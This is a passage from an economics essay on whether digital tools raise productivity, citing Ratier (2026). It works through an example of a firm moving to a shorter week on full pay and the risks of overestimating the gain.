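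The objection about measurement is harder to answer. Ratier (2026), in slides for an event at the National Assembly, compares successive waves of digital technology. Personal computers brought weak productivity gains from 1985 to 1995, and gains accelerated strongly only in the following decade, with the internet and networked business software. They then slowed with smartphones and cloud computing, and since 2020 any recovery has been barely visible in the statistics. Ratier adds that some researchers think digital tools now bring more mental strain than economic benefit.

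A company can measure its own productivity gain better by counting files processed or calls answered than by looking at national statistics. Even so, overestimating the gain would be expensive. If the firm in the illustration moved to a week of 33 hours and 20 minutes on full pay and productivity then rose by only 2 percent, output would fall by almost 3 percent and the owners would lose €5,000 a week. It would be safer to start with a bonus tied to measured results and turn it into shorter hours or higher wages once the gain had lasted a year or two. But by then the firm may have stopped replacing people who leave, and employees would be negotiating with fewer union members and less bargaining power.
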